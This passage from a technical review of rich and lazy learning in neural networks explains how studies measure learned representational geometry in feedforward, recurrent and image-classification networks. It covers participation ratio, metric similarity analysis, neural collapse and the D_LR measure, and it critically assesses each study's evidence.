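The number of dimensions in the human data did not follow the networks' pattern. Activity in early visual cortex needed nine components to reach 95% of the variance, while the frontal and parietal regions needed 15 to 19. If fewer dimensions meant richer learning, visual cortex would look richer than those regions. Flesch and colleagues reported that two components were enough for a reliable fit to the perpendicular strips, and that keeping more than six brought no benefit. But the fit of the grid in visual cortex behaved similarly, so this test does not distinguish the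 two geometries. The resemblance to rich networks is in how the representations are arranged rather than how many dimensions they fill.

The resemblance also does not show how the brain learned, because networks that started with large weights reached the same rich geometry when Flesch and colleagues penalised large weights during training. They therefore treat initial weight size as a way to produce different geometries, not as a model of the connections between neurons.

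### XOR on a continuous surface

The exclusive-or function (XOR) outputs 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds, and no linear function of the two conditions can compute it. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* extends the task to a continuous set of inputs. Two angles, θ₁ and θ₂, specify each input, which has the four coordinates

(cos θ₁, sin θ₁, cos θ₂, sin θ₂)

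The inputs form a torus, the surface traced by two independent circles. In the simplest version, each condition holds when the sine of its angle is positive, so the cosines don't matter.

The study trained networks with 100 hidden tanh neurons from either small initial weights, which made them rich, or large ones, which made them lazy. Rich networks learned to ignore the cosines, whereas lazy ones kept random, nearly perpendicular projections of all four coordinates, so the participation ratio of the hidden layer was low in the rich networks and high in the lazy ones. The four coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so projecting all of them equally gives the total inputs to the hidden neurons a participation ratio of 4, while projecting only the sines gives 2. The tanh then bends the surface and changes these values.

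The study also held out a patch of the torus during training, though its exact size is unclear because the printed bounds cover the entire torus. Only the rich networks classified inputs from this patch correctly. The symmetry of the sine explains the difference. Since sin θ = sin(π − θ), a network that does not represent the cosine gives the angles θ and π − θ the same representation, so training on one determines the output for the other. A lazy network also represents the cosine, which has opposite signs at the two angles, so training on one angle does not determine its output for the other.

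The learned surfaces also differed in intrinsic curvature, which is bending that can be detected from distances within the surface. It is positive on a sphere, negative on a saddle, and zero on a flat sheet, even a rolled-up one. The input torus has zero curvature everywhere. In the rich networks, the curvature of the hidden surface had large positive peaks at the centres of the classes, where each angle is π/2 or 3π/2. The sine reaches its maximum or minimum at these angles, so ignoring the cosine folds each circle back on itself there. The lazy surfaces were mostly flat, with small positive and negative peaks in random places.

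Rich learning does not always produce large peaks, though. When the experimenters added noise to the angles during training, the curvature near the class centres of rich networks decreased and eventually became negative.

As in linear networks, whether rich learning gives a low dimension depends on the task. Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield (2022), in *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents*, illustrate the two regimes with the ordinary XOR problem, which has four inputs, all relevant. In their rich network, the weights of the hidden neurons turn towards the individual inputs. Suppose the inputs are the corners of a square, (±1, ±1), and each ReLU neuron ends up pointing at one corner. Each corner then activates its own group of neurons. If the groups are equally strong, the four representations are equally far apart and have a participation ratio of 3. In a wide layer of random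 ReLU neurons, which lazy training would hardly change, the same inputs have a participation ratio of about 2.6. Rich learning raises the dimension on this task because it strengthens the direction that encodes the combination of the two input coordinates.

### Comparing surfaces by their intrinsic geometry

Most methods of comparing two networks use extrinsic geometry, the positions of the representations in the space of neural activity. Procrustes analysis, for example, rotates one set of points to match another as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. Intrinsic geometry concerns only distances along the surface that the representations form. Rolling up a flat sheet changes its extrinsic geometry but not its intrinsic geometry.

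*Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* introduces metric similarity analysis (MSA), which compares intrinsic geometries as follows:

1. At a point p on the input surface, calculate the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the representation with respect to the coordinates of the surface.
2. Form the pullback metric G = JᵀJ. For a small step v along the input surface, vᵀGv is the squared length of the corresponding step in the hidden layer.
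3. Do the same for the other network to get G′, and solve Gv = λG′v. The largest and smallest solutions, λ_max and λ_min, are the extreme ratios between the squared lengths that a step has in the two networks.
4. Calculate the distance at this point, 1 − √(λ_min/λ_max).
5. Average the distance over the input surface.

If one network leaves a flat square unchanged and another doubles the square's width, the ratios are 4 and 1, and the MSA distance is 1 − √(1/4) = 0.5. If the second network doubled both width and height, the distance would be 0, because MSA ignores overall scale.

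Two surfaces can be almost identical extrinsically but not intrinsically. If we replace p₁ with p₁ + 0.01 sin(50p₁) on a square with coordinates p₁ and p₂ between −1 and 1, no point moves by more than 0.01, so Procrustes analysis would find a nearly perfect match. But the change stretches some places by a factor of 1.5 and compresses others to half their width, which gives an average MSA distance of about 0.27. MSA distances can therefore be large because of ripples too small to matter to the readout.

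The study tested MSA on the two regimes by training networks with one hidden tanh layer to assign points on a square to classes, again from small or large initial weights. Procrustes similarity between rich and lazy networks was nearly perfect. Their MSA similarity was low compared with that between networks from the same regime that started from different random weights. The rich networks stretched the surface near the class boundaries and concentrated the points around the class centres, while the lazy networks kept the geometry of their random initial weights.

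RSA and canonical correlation analysis also showed little difference between the regimes, although RSA had clearly separated them in the blob experiment. The difference between the tasks probably explains this. The blob networks had an irrelevant feature to compress in each context, which changes the distances between representations a lot, whereas the points on the square had no such context-dependent feature. The results on the square therefore don't show that extrinsic methods fail in general.

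MSA also misses any warping that stretches the surface equally in all directions, even if the amount varies from place to place, because it compares ratios at each point separately. If the inputs lie on a curve, there is only one direction, so λ_min equals λ_max and the distance is always zero. MSA therefore cannot distinguish the lazy and rich versions of the two-weight network. It also requires a known input surface and access to the network's function, whereas RSA and CKA need only a sample of activity.

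Finally, MSA compares two networks and does not measure the richness of either. When the study also varied the number of classes and the random seed, similarity fell steadily as more of these settings differed. A low score could therefore come from a different task or seed. This study and the one on the torus are also not fully independent, since Arthur Pellegrino is an author of both.

### Learning one task after another

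The dimension of a representation could also affect how much a new task disrupts an old one. Korte, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* with small recurrent networks, which feed their hidden activity back into themselves. These networks were close to shallow ones because each trial lasted only two time steps and the activity started afresh on each trial.

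In task A, a network learned where each of six plants belonged on a circular dial in summer and in winter. The two positions differed by a fixed angle, called the rule. The network then learned task B, which used six new plants and either the same rule, a slightly different rule or a very different one, before returning to task A. One version, the single network, had 50 hidden neurons. The other, the modular network, had two unconnected groups of 25, one for each task's plants, with a shared readout. The experimenters multiplied the initial weights by factors from 0.001 to 2.

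They measured dimension as the number of principal components needed to reach 99% of the variance. With 12 plants, this number cannot exceed 11. The dimension fell sharply in both types of network as the initial weights became smaller. With large weights, the two types retained task A about equally well. With the smallest weights, the single network lost accuracy on task A after learning a very different rule, while the modular network did not.

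Korte and colleagues explain that a high-dimensional representation has room for both tasks, while in a low-dimensional one the tasks compete for the same few directions. The networks' equations support this. Every plant has its own input unit, so large random weights give different plants nearly perpendicular representations, and changing the readout for one plant hardly affects the others. In a rich single network, plants from both tasks share directions, so the same change affects them all.

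The modular network is protected from interference between tasks at every weight scale. Neurons in the task A group receive no input from a task B plant and have no bias terms, so their output is zero. Training on task B therefore leaves their weights and their part of the readout unchanged, and can affect task A only through the readout's bias. The gap between the two architectures appears at low dimension because the single network becomes vulnerable to interference there.

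*Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the study, added controls for width, depth and connections between the groups, and found the same pattern. Both versions report that in low-dimensional modular networks, the angle between the two tasks' subspaces grew as the rules became more different. That finding is hard to reconcile with the published design, in which the tasks activate separate neurons and their subspaces should always be perpendicular. The later paper also describes the measurement inconsistently, as the largest angle between subspaces in the main text and the smallest in the appendix. These problems make the results on angles less secure than those on memory.

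Korte and colleagues caution that changing the weight scale does not isolate the effect of dimension, because it also changes the course of optimisation and how well-conditioned the problem is. In a control experiment, scaling only the input weights changed both dimension and behaviour less than scaling both the input and recurrent weights. This result is consistent with dimension affecting behaviour, but also with another factor affecting both. A direct test would restrict the dimension, for instance with a narrow layer, while keeping the initial weight scale fixed.

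### How tanh and ReLU lead to different geometries

The experiments above used different activation functions, and this choice alone can change the learned geometry. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four clusters of points into two classes. In tanh networks, the two clusters of each class moved together, so the representation reflected the labels. ReLU networks kept more of the original arrangement. During training, groupings of the clusters that were unrelated to the task became easier for a linear classifier to separate in ReLU networks and harder in tanh networks.

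The gradient explains the difference. If f is the activation function and **w** contains a hidden neuron's input weights, each training step changes them by an amount proportional to

Δ**w** = Σᵢ εᵢ f′(**w**·**x**ᵢ) **x**ᵢ

where εᵢ is the output error on input **x**ᵢ multiplied by the neuron's readout weight. Consider two inputs from the same class with equal errors, and suppose that **w**·**x**₁ = 2 and **w**·**x**₂ = −0.2. For ReLU, the slopes f′ are 1 and 0, so the neuron moves only towards **x**₁, which it already prefers. For tanh, the slopes are about 0.07 and 0.96, so it moves mostly towards **x**₂. ReLU neurons therefore tend to specialise in some members of a class, while tanh neurons even out their responses to all of them.

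Alleman and colleagues confirmed that the flat ends of tanh are the main cause. A ReLU whose output could not exceed 1 behaved almost exactly like tanh. Shifting an ordinary ReLU so that it was linear around zero made the representation only modestly more label-like.

When the input clusters formed an XOR problem, neither tanh nor ReLU networks learned a representation closely aligned with the labels, because one hidden layer cannot fully remove the input structure. As the classes became easier to separate linearly, label alignment rose abruptly in tanh networks and gradually in ReLU networks. Strong input noise during training made tanh networks behave more like ReLU networks. The difference between activation functions also appeared in networks with 5 and 10 hidden layers and in convolutional image classifiers.

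Low alignment with the labels is therefore not a reliable sign of lazy learning, because it can also result from ReLU neurons, noisy training or an XOR-like task. However, Alleman and colleagues did not match their tanh and ReLU networks for richness, so some of the difference between them could reflect how far each network moved from its initial state. *Evolution of neural activity in circuits bridging sensory and abstract knowledge* relates both initial connectivity and the activation function to how selectively neurons respond to category and context.

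### Similar kernels with different codes

In *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024) compared activation functions within the rich regime. They scaled the output by one over the width, which keeps wide networks in that regime. They derived the distribution of weights that results from long, noisy training with weight decay, and checked it in simulations.

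On a task with unrelated inputs and randomly assigned classes, the similarity matrices of the hidden layer looked much alike for all three activation functions. Each had blocks of high similarity within classes. The individual neurons, however, encoded the classes in different ways:

| Activation function | Code | Responses of individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Analog | Every neuron responds to all classes, with varying strength |
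| Sigmoidal | Redundant | Large groups of neurons respond to the same combination of classes |
| ReLU | Sparse | A few neurons respond strongly to one class each, and the rest carry little class information |

With three classes and 500 ReLU neurons, only three neurons carried most of the information about the task. Deleting them should remove most of that information, whereas deleting three neurons from the sigmoidal network should remove little.

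Measures based on inner products or distances between representations cannot detect this difference. Whether each of two classes activates one neuron or half of all the neurons, the similarity matrix is the same apart from its scale. The participation ratio, the effective rank, CKA, manifold capacity and estimates of intrinsic dimension would therefore be the same too. MSA cannot identify the code either, because rotating the space of neural activity does not change it. Detecting the code requires looking at the responses of individual neurons.

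Equally rich networks can thus have similar overall geometry but differ in how their neurons encode the classes. Alleman and colleagues found that the overall geometry can also depend on the activation function. The two results come from different training procedures, and strong weight decay may remove some of the input structure that ordinary ReLU networks retain.

Even with the activation function fixed, a small change to the task can change which codes the neurons use. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky trained sigmoidal networks to output 1 for the correct class and a lower value for the other two. When the lower value was 0.1, the neurons used six codes, one for each single class and each pair of classes. At 0.4, only the codes for the three pairs remained, and at 0.5 a fourth code appeared, for all three classes.

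The linear networks also show that a network can have strong features and still make the same average prediction for every input as a lazy network. Their test error was lower only because their predictions varied less from one sampled set of weights to another.

Van Meegen and Sompolinsky obtained sparse and redundant codes without training noise as well. They suggest that earlier studies missed these codes because few people adjust weight decay to the size of the dataset. It is unclear how often the codes appear under ordinary training.

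## Recurrent networks trained on neuroscience tasks

A shallow network responds to each input in a single pass, but many tasks require an animal to remember something or to combine evidence over time. Neuroscientists model these tasks with recurrent neural networks (RNNs), whose hidden neurons send signals back to one another at every time step. In a common version, the hidden state h changes as follows:

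hₜ₊₁ = ρhₜ + (1 − ρ)(W_h f(hₜ) + W_x xₜ)

Here xₜ is the input at time t, f is the activation function, and ρ sets how much of the old state carries over. The recurrent weights W_h stay fixed within a trial, and a linear readout converts f(hₜ) into the output. Each trial traces a path through the space of neural activity.

Experimenters can record this path for many neurons in a brain, but they cannot yet track changes in synaptic weights precisely, as Chou and colleagues point out. Neuroscientists therefore cannot use relative weight change or the tangent kernel and need measures based on activity. In artificial RNNs, researchers can compare those measures with the weight changes.

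### The rank of the initial connections

Earlier experiments mostly set richness through the size of the initial weights. Liu, Baratin and colleagues (2024), in *How connectivity structure shapes rich and lazy learning in neural circuits*, kept the size fixed and varied the rank of the recurrent weights instead. They generated a random matrix, kept only its largest singular values, and rescaled the result to its original total squared size. The networks then learned one of four tasks:

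- deciding which of two noisy signals was stronger
- judging whether a stimulus matched one shown before a delay
- making a decision that depended on context
- classifying handwritten digits presented one row at a time

The group measured how much the weights changed and computed two alignment scores. Representation alignment compares the inner products between hidden states before and after training, and kernel alignment compares the tangent kernel before and after training. Both scores resemble CKA without the centring. On all four tasks, networks with low-rank initial weights changed more by all three measures, although all the networks reached similar losses.

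Rescaling strengthens the remaining directions, which could itself alter the network's dynamics, but the trend was similar when Liu and colleagues held the largest eigenvalue fixed. It also held for initial weights modelled on biological circuits, including a wiring diagram from electron microscopy and networks in which each neuron was purely excitatory or purely inhibitory. These initial weights had a lower effective rank than random weights, using a definition based on how many eigenvalues are comparable to the largest.

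To explain the trend, the group analysed a two-layer linear network with one output, whitened inputs and small initial weights. As in the linear networks discussed earlier, training leaves the representation with almost all its variance along the one input direction that the target uses. A random low-rank representation is likely to be nearly perpendicular to that direction, so its similarities have to change a lot. A full-rank representation already includes the direction, along with all the others. With ten input dimensions and two layers of equal initial size, the theory gives these values:

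| Initial first-layer weights | Representation alignment | Kernel alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Full rank, all singular values equal | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| Rank one, random direction (average) | 0.10 | 0.93 |
| Rank one, along the target direction | 1 | 1 |

The kernel values differ little because the readout contributes equally to the kernel in every direction, both before and after training. The last row is an exception to the rule that low rank leads to larger changes. If the initial weights already point along the target direction, the pattern of similarities does not have to change. Liu and colleagues suggest that evolution or development could prepare a brain circuit for particular tasks in this way.

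All three networks in the table count as rich by the usual definition, because their initial weights are small. Liu and colleagues therefore introduce "effective" richness, which depends on how much the network changed during training on a given task. The third network is effectively lazy by the alignment scores. But its small weights still have to grow, and the scores don't depend on overall scale, so "lazy" here means only that the pattern of similarities stayed the same.

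### Different starting points, similar final capacity

The networks in the table end with the same representation and differ only in where they started. Chou and colleagues found something similar when they repeated the rank experiment and measured manifold capacity, which is how easily a linear readout can separate groups of hidden states. Their networks had 300 ReLU neurons and trained for 10,000 steps. Low-rank networks gained more capacity, consistent with the weight changes Liu and colleagues found. But they also started with less, so final capacity was about the same at every rank.

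Final capacity therefore does not show how much a network learned. Suppose two networks finish training at a capacity of 0.5, but one started at 0.1 and the other at 0.4. The first gained four times as much capacity, but a researcher who measured them only after training would find no difference.

If every network finishes at the same capacity, ranking the networks by their gain in capacity just reverses their ranking by initial capacity, so a researcher could produce it without training any of them. In this experiment, the gain therefore measures how much separability the initial network lacked, but not how training supplied it.

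Networks with low initial rank finished with a larger manifold radius and a smaller manifold dimension than those with high initial rank, and the two differences offset each other in the capacity. Low-rank recurrent weights send signals back along only a few directions, so some of the difference in radius and dimension may have existed before training and may not reflect how much the networks learned. The Gaussian-cloud networks also reached different combinations of radius and dimension depending on their inputs and tasks.

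An RNN's initial weights can affect its final representation even after it has learned a lot. The review *From lazy to rich to exclusive task representations in neural networks* (Farrell, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown, 2023) describes RNNs in which the random part of the initial weights persisted throughout training, while the learned change had a low rank that matched the task. A network with a high-dimensional representation could therefore have learned a lot while keeping much of its initial randomness.

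### When training compresses and when it expands

*Gradient-based learning drives robust representations in recurrent neural networks* (Farrell, Recanatesi and colleagues, 2022) attributes the learned representations to a balance between compression and expansion. *Revealing structure in trained neural networks through dimensionality-based methods* (Farrell, 2020) describes an earlier version of this work in detail. An RNN with 200 tanh neurons received an input for one time step, ran without input for nine more, and then assigned the input to one of two classes. The inputs came from Gaussian clusters with random class labels, and the cluster centres spanned either 200 dimensions or two.

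The initial weights made the networks either weakly or strongly chaotic. In a chaotic network, small differences between hidden states grow over time. The weakly chaotic networks were at the "edge of chaos", near the transition to stable dynamics. The random part of the weights was 12.5 times as strong in the strongly chaotic networks as in the weakly chaotic ones.

Farrell measured dimension with the participation ratio at every time step:

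| Inputs | Initial dynamics | Participation ratio after training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 dimensions | Either | Falls during the trial and is low at the readout | Perfect |
| Two dimensions, sent to all neurons | Edge of chaos | Rises moderately until about step 7 | Lower than with strong chaos |
| Two dimensions, sent to all neurons | Strongly chaotic | Rises steeply until about step 7, then falls by step 10 | Nearly perfect |
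| Two dimensions, sent to two neurons | Edge of chaos | Rises little | About 75% |
| Two dimensions, sent to two neurons | Strongly chaotic | Rises further than before training | Nearly perfect |

The number of input dimensions explains much of this pattern. The classes were already linearly separable in 200 dimensions, so the network could discard directions and still classify every input. In two dimensions, no straight line separated the 60 randomly labelled clusters, so the network had to expand the representation before a linear readout could classify them.

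Strong chaos provides much of this expansion without learning. Even before training, the strongly chaotic networks made the two-dimensional inputs linearly separable by the readout. From the same starting dynamics, training added the compression after step 7 when the inputs went to all neurons, but increased the dimension when they went to only two.

The choice of time step also matters. In the third row of the table, comparing the first step with step 7 shows expansion, while comparing step 7 with step 10 shows compression. Neither comparison measures the effect of training, which requires comparing the same step before and after learning.

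Farrell also examined what training had added besides separability, by fitting a linear classifier to the hidden states for 80% of the clusters and testing it on the other 20%. With 200-dimensional inputs, the classifier did poorly on untrained networks and perfectly on trained ones. This means that the trained network had gathered the clusters of each class together, so that a boundary fitted to some of them also worked for the rest. It does not mean that the network could guess the classes of unfamiliar clusters, because the labels were random.

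The compression also depended on the training procedure, and generally appeared only when each update used a small batch of examples rather than the entire dataset. Networks with tanh neurons and cross-entropy loss, a standard loss for classification, however, showed compression either way. For two-dimensional inputs sent to all neurons, doubling the learning rate could strongly suppress the expansion, and halving it made the later compression much weaker. So a change in dimension can reflect the optimiser's settings as well as the task and the initial weights.

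### Chaos and the degree of rich learning

Mastrovito, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Transition to chaos separates learning regimes and relates to measure of consciousness*, found that RNNs learn richly when their connections are weaker than the strength at which the network becomes chaotic, and reach lazier solutions when their connections are stronger. This fits Farrell's finding that strongly chaotic networks can separate the classes before training, so their recurrent weights need to change less.

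Clark, Bordelon and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, disorder, and dynamics in task-trained recurrent neural circuits*, found that dimension can rise at first as learning becomes richer, rather than falling steadily. They set richness by dividing the network's output by a factor γ. Only the readout learns when γ is close to zero, and training reshapes the recurrent weights more as γ increases.

The group trained initially chaotic networks to generate one period of an oscillation, then let them run for four more periods. As γ increased, the participation ratio over the whole run rose, then fell towards 2, the value for a pure oscillation. The activity was chaotic with small γ, repeated regularly beyond the training period with large γ, and combined the two behaviors with intermediate γ.

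A simplified example shows why the combination can have the highest dimension. Suppose chaotic activity has equal variance in 20 directions and the learned oscillation occupies two others. The participation ratio is 20 without the oscillation and 22 when the oscillation has the same variance per direction as the chaos. If the oscillation has ten times the chaos's variance per direction, the ratio falls to 7.3.

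The same participation ratio can therefore occur at two levels of richness, one on each side of the peak. Clark and colleagues found similar curves in linear RNNs and, when the random connections were strong, in networks trained on a reaching task. Measuring dimension before training as well would not remove this ambiguity, because a small increase could mean that the network learned a little or that it had already passed the peak.

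### Aligned and oblique activity

Another approach compares the activity with the readout. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues, 2024) calls dynamics aligned if the readout weights correlate strongly with the largest principal components of the activity, and oblique if they correlate weakly. In RNNs trained on several neuroscience tasks, large readout weights led to oblique dynamics and small ones to aligned dynamics.

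The output equals the length of the readout vector times the length of the activity vector times the cosine of the angle between them. If the readout vector is ten times as long and the activity stays the same size, the cosine needs to be only a tenth as large to produce the same output. A network with large readout weights can therefore produce the correct output while most of its activity varies in other directions. Clark and colleagues report that Schuessler's group identified aligned dynamics with rich learning and oblique dynamics with lazy learning.

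This measure is useful in neuroscience because researchers can compute it without knowing the synaptic weights within the recorded circuit. Schuessler and colleagues applied it to recordings from a cycling task, brain-computer interface experiments and a public benchmark of neural data. In a brain-computer interface, the experimenter chooses the output weights, which convert neural activity into cursor movement, so the group could calculate the correlation directly. In other experiments, researchers have to estimate the output weights from the recordings.

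Alignment is still not enough to infer how the circuit learned. If an experimenter chose interface weights along the largest principal components, the activity would be aligned before the animal had learned to use the interface. In an ordinary circuit, aligned activity could likewise come from earlier learning or development. Schuessler and colleagues also found that oblique networks tended to solve the same task with different dynamics, while aligned networks were much more alike. Comparing several animals could therefore provide evidence about the regime that a single recording cannot, though animals may also differ for other reasons.

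### Matching a model to motor cortex

Clark and colleagues used their family of networks to estimate how much learning had reshaped a brain circuit. They trained RNNs with 1,024 neurons to reproduce the activity of eight muscles while a macaque made 27 different reaching movements. The networks produced accurate muscle signals across the range of γ, so the group could not identify the best model of the brain from their outputs alone. They then used CKA to compare the networks' activity with recordings from the monkey's motor and premotor cortex.

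Networks close to the lazy limit matched the recordings poorly. The match improved sharply as γ increased from zero and, for most networks with strong random connections, peaked at a γ of around 0.1. It declined at larger values, clearly by some similarity measures and less so by others. Individual neurons followed a similar pattern. In nearly lazy networks, especially those with weaker random connections, a neuron's activity was almost the same for every reach, whereas cortical neurons responded differently to different reaches.

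This is good evidence against one specific model, a random recurrent network in which only the readout has learned. Clark and colleagues also suggest that the best-fitting γ measures how much task learning restructured the circuit. That inference assumes that the circuit began with random connections and learned in roughly the way the model did. A circuit that already had suitable structure could produce the same activity after changing little while learning the task. The recordings show a monkey performing the reaches, not learning them, so they cannot distinguish these two possibilities.

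Recording an animal before and after learning would help, but the starting point is less clear in a brain than in a model. Farrell, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown note that a circuit early in development may have few or weak connections, whereas an adult learning a new task already has a lifetime of learning behind it. Whether learning looks lazy or rich can depend on when the experimenter makes the two recordings.

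The two recordings must also include similar numbers of neurons because of the sampling bias that Chun and colleagues analysed. If the true dimension is 50 and the number of inputs is very large, recording 200 neurons instead of 100 would raise the participation ratio from about 33 to 40, even if the animal had learned nothing.

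## Image classifiers, class collapse and the rank of features

Richer learning can raise or lower the dimension of the activity in recurrent networks, but its effect is more regular in image classifiers. If training continues long after a classifier has fitted its training images, the representations of each class tend to shrink towards a single point, and the number of dimensions filled by all the classes together approaches the number of classes. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this state in 2020 and named it neural collapse. Other researchers have since treated it as a sign of rich learning, and the low-rank measure D_LR generalises it.

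### The geometry of collapse

Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, list four properties of complete collapse, for C equally common classes:

- NC1: the representation of every training input equals the mean of its class.
- NC2: the class means, measured from their overall average, have equal lengths and equal angles between them.
- NC3: the readout weights for each class point in the direction of that class's mean.
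- NC4: the readout's bias is the same for every class.

Together, these properties make the network assign each input to the class with the nearest mean.

With three classes, the centred means form an equilateral triangle. With ten, the cosine between any two is −1/9, an angle of about 96°. For C classes, the means span C − 1 dimensions with equal variance in each, so their participation ratio and effective rank are both C − 1.

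Koromilas and colleagues explain that standard training with cross-entropy loss rarely reaches complete collapse, because the network can keep lowering the loss by enlarging its outputs without improving the angles between classes. Weight decay on the readout does not prevent this, because halving the readout weights and doubling the representations reduces the penalty without changing the outputs. Incomplete collapse is therefore weak evidence of lazy learning.

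Some structure within classes can even grow while the points converge. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) compares "connectomes", which are descriptions of network activity modelled on brain imaging. Late in training, the connectomes within each class became more variable, even as the representations showed NC1 and NC2.

### Why collapse suggests rich learning

The usual theory does not model how the earlier layers work. *Neural collapse with unconstrained features* (2020) treats the representation of each training input as a set of free parameters, and finds that gradient descent leads to collapse when these parameters start near zero. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) justifies this simplification by arguing that very large networks can produce almost any representation of their training data.

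The simplified model is a linear network with two layers, so it has the same low-rank bias as other linear networks. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a short argument. Let each row of H be the representation of one training input, let W be the readout, and let Y contain the labels, with a 1 in the column of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. A network that fits its data satisfies

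HW = Y

If training starts from small weights, the two layers also stay balanced:

HᵀH = WWᵀ

The matrix WWᵀ has rank at most C, so H does too, however many neurons the layer has.

The same two equations determine the rest of the geometry. Together they imply that (HHᵀ)² = YYᵀ. With m training inputs per class, the solution is

HHᵀ = YYᵀ / √m

The inner product between two representations is therefore 1/√m if they share a class and 0 otherwise, so representations within a class are identical and those of different classes are perpendicular. Subtracting the overall average gives the equal angles of NC2. If H starts large and barely moves, the layers are not balanced, and the readout can fit the labels without collapse.

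*Neural Collapse Beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (2025) also models the layers that produce the features. It proves that gradient descent with very small steps leads to NC1 in a three-layer network in the mean-field regime, a wide-network limit in which features can change during training. Part of the proof shows that NC1 holds approximately wherever the loss and its gradient are both small. In this model, collapse is therefore a property of the solution that training reaches and cannot be used to infer how training got there.

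### Hard rank and participation ratio during collapse

Collapse should reduce the rank of the representation, but different measures of rank can show this drop at different times. Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, trained MLPs with five hidden layers of 512 neurons on handwritten digits, using cross-entropy loss for 200 epochs and then squared error for another 400. In three networks, they compared the end of the cross-entropy phase with the first epoch at which their measure of within-class variability fell below 0.01.

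| Network | Hard rank before | Hard rank after | Participation ratio before | Participation ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 50 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 138 | 50 | 7.8 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 105 | 45 | 7.0 | 7.8 |

Hard rank here is the number of singular values larger than a ten-thousandth of the largest. Variance along a direction is proportional to the square of its singular value, so hard rank counts directions with as little as about a hundred-millionth of the leading direction's variance. Such directions barely affect the participation ratio. If nine directions have variance 1 and another hundred have variance 0.000001, the hard rank is 109 and the participation ratio is 9.0. If training then reduces the small variances to a ten-thousandth of their size, the hard rank drops to 9 but the participation ratio stays at 9.0.

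Truong and Phan conclude that collapse mainly removed a weak tail from an existing low-dimensional structure. They present this as a secondary observation on one architecture and one dataset. The comparison starts after 200 epochs, when the network had already learned to classify the digits, so it shows that the participation ratio can miss the last stage of training, but not that it would miss earlier learning. The loss function also changed between the two measurements, which could have affected the tail.

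*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tracked effective rank over a whole training run and found that it fell sharply after a short initial phase, both in fully connected networks on digits and in ResNets on CIFAR-10. In the largest fully connected network, it fell to as little as 1/300 of its earlier value. However, this version of effective rank depends on the size of the weights, and it reached zero in most layers of the largest ResNet. The entropy-based effective rank ignores overall scale and cannot be lower than 1, so the two measures are not comparable.

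### How D_LR works

Counting dimensions does not show whether the network uses them. D_LR instead compares the representation with the network's own outputs. Nam and colleagues, who presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, start from the idea that an ideally rich network develops only the features its outputs need. The calculation has four steps:

1. Pass n inputs through the network and record the representation φ(x) and the C outputs for each.
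2. Form the feature kernel K, the n × n matrix of inner products φ(x)·φ(x′).
3. Treat each output as a list of n values, one per input. Let P be the matrix that projects any such list onto the space spanned by the C outputs.
4. Calculate D_LR = 1 − CKA(K, P).

D_LR is 0 only if the representation varies in exactly the directions that the outputs use, with equal variance in each. Centring removes any component that is the same for every input, which usually leaves C − 1 directions to compare in C-way classification.

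For example, take the four corners of a square, (±1, ±1), as inputs. The network outputs x₁, and its representation is (x₁, b·x₂), where b determines how much of the irrelevant coordinate remains. The definition then gives

D_LR = 1 − 1/√(1 + b⁴)

| b | D_LR | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.5 |

If training reduced b from 2 to 0.5, the participation ratio would be the same before and after, but D_LR would fall from 0.76 to 0.03. The participation ratio depends only on how uneven the variances are, while D_LR also depends on whether the coordinate that the output uses has the larger variance.

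Nam and colleagues proved that D_LR = 0 implies NC1 and NC2 when a network fits balanced classes perfectly. They first show that the inner product between an input's representation and the centred mean of class i takes only two values, proportional to C − 1 if the input belongs to class i and to −1 otherwise. Inputs from the same class therefore do not differ along the class means. The centred representation varies only along these directions, so inputs from the same class have the same representation, which is NC1. Averaging the inner products over each class gives the equal lengths and angles of NC2.

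Unlike NC1, D_LR does not require class labels, so it also applies to regression and to test data. When Nam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to output a digit's value as a single number, the network's representation used two features, one of them constant, instead of the usual ten.

The calculation takes little compute because it uses only the last layer's activations and the outputs. Nam and colleagues give the number of operations as proportional to npC, where p is the number of neurons in the last layer. This covers the comparison between features and outputs, but the normalisation in CKA also requires the total squared size of K, which takes about np² operations. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, that is about a billion multiplications, far fewer than the tangent kernel would require.

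### Tests on networks of known richness

The table gives the full results for Nam and colleagues' three networks with rescaled targets, where a larger divisor should make training lazier.

| Measure | Targets ÷ 0.2 (richest) | Targets ÷ 2 | Targets ÷ 20 (laziest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D_LR | 0.049 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| Similarity to initial feature kernel | 0.068 | 0.041 | 0.052 |
| Squared size of weights | 3,400 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
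| NC1 measure | 23,000 | 3,200 | 810 |
| Total within-class variance | 2.0 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

For every measure in the table, a lower value is supposed to indicate richer learning. Only D_LR gives the expected order, and its differences are large compared with the variation between repeated runs.

Even in the laziest network, the final feature kernel had a similarity of only 0.052 to the initial one. Its features had not stayed nearly fixed, so the network was not lazy in the usual sense, and it is unclear what the experiment varied. Kernel similarity may have failed to rank the three networks because it was close to its minimum in all of them. D_LR ranked them by how closely their features matched their outputs, not by how far the features had moved.

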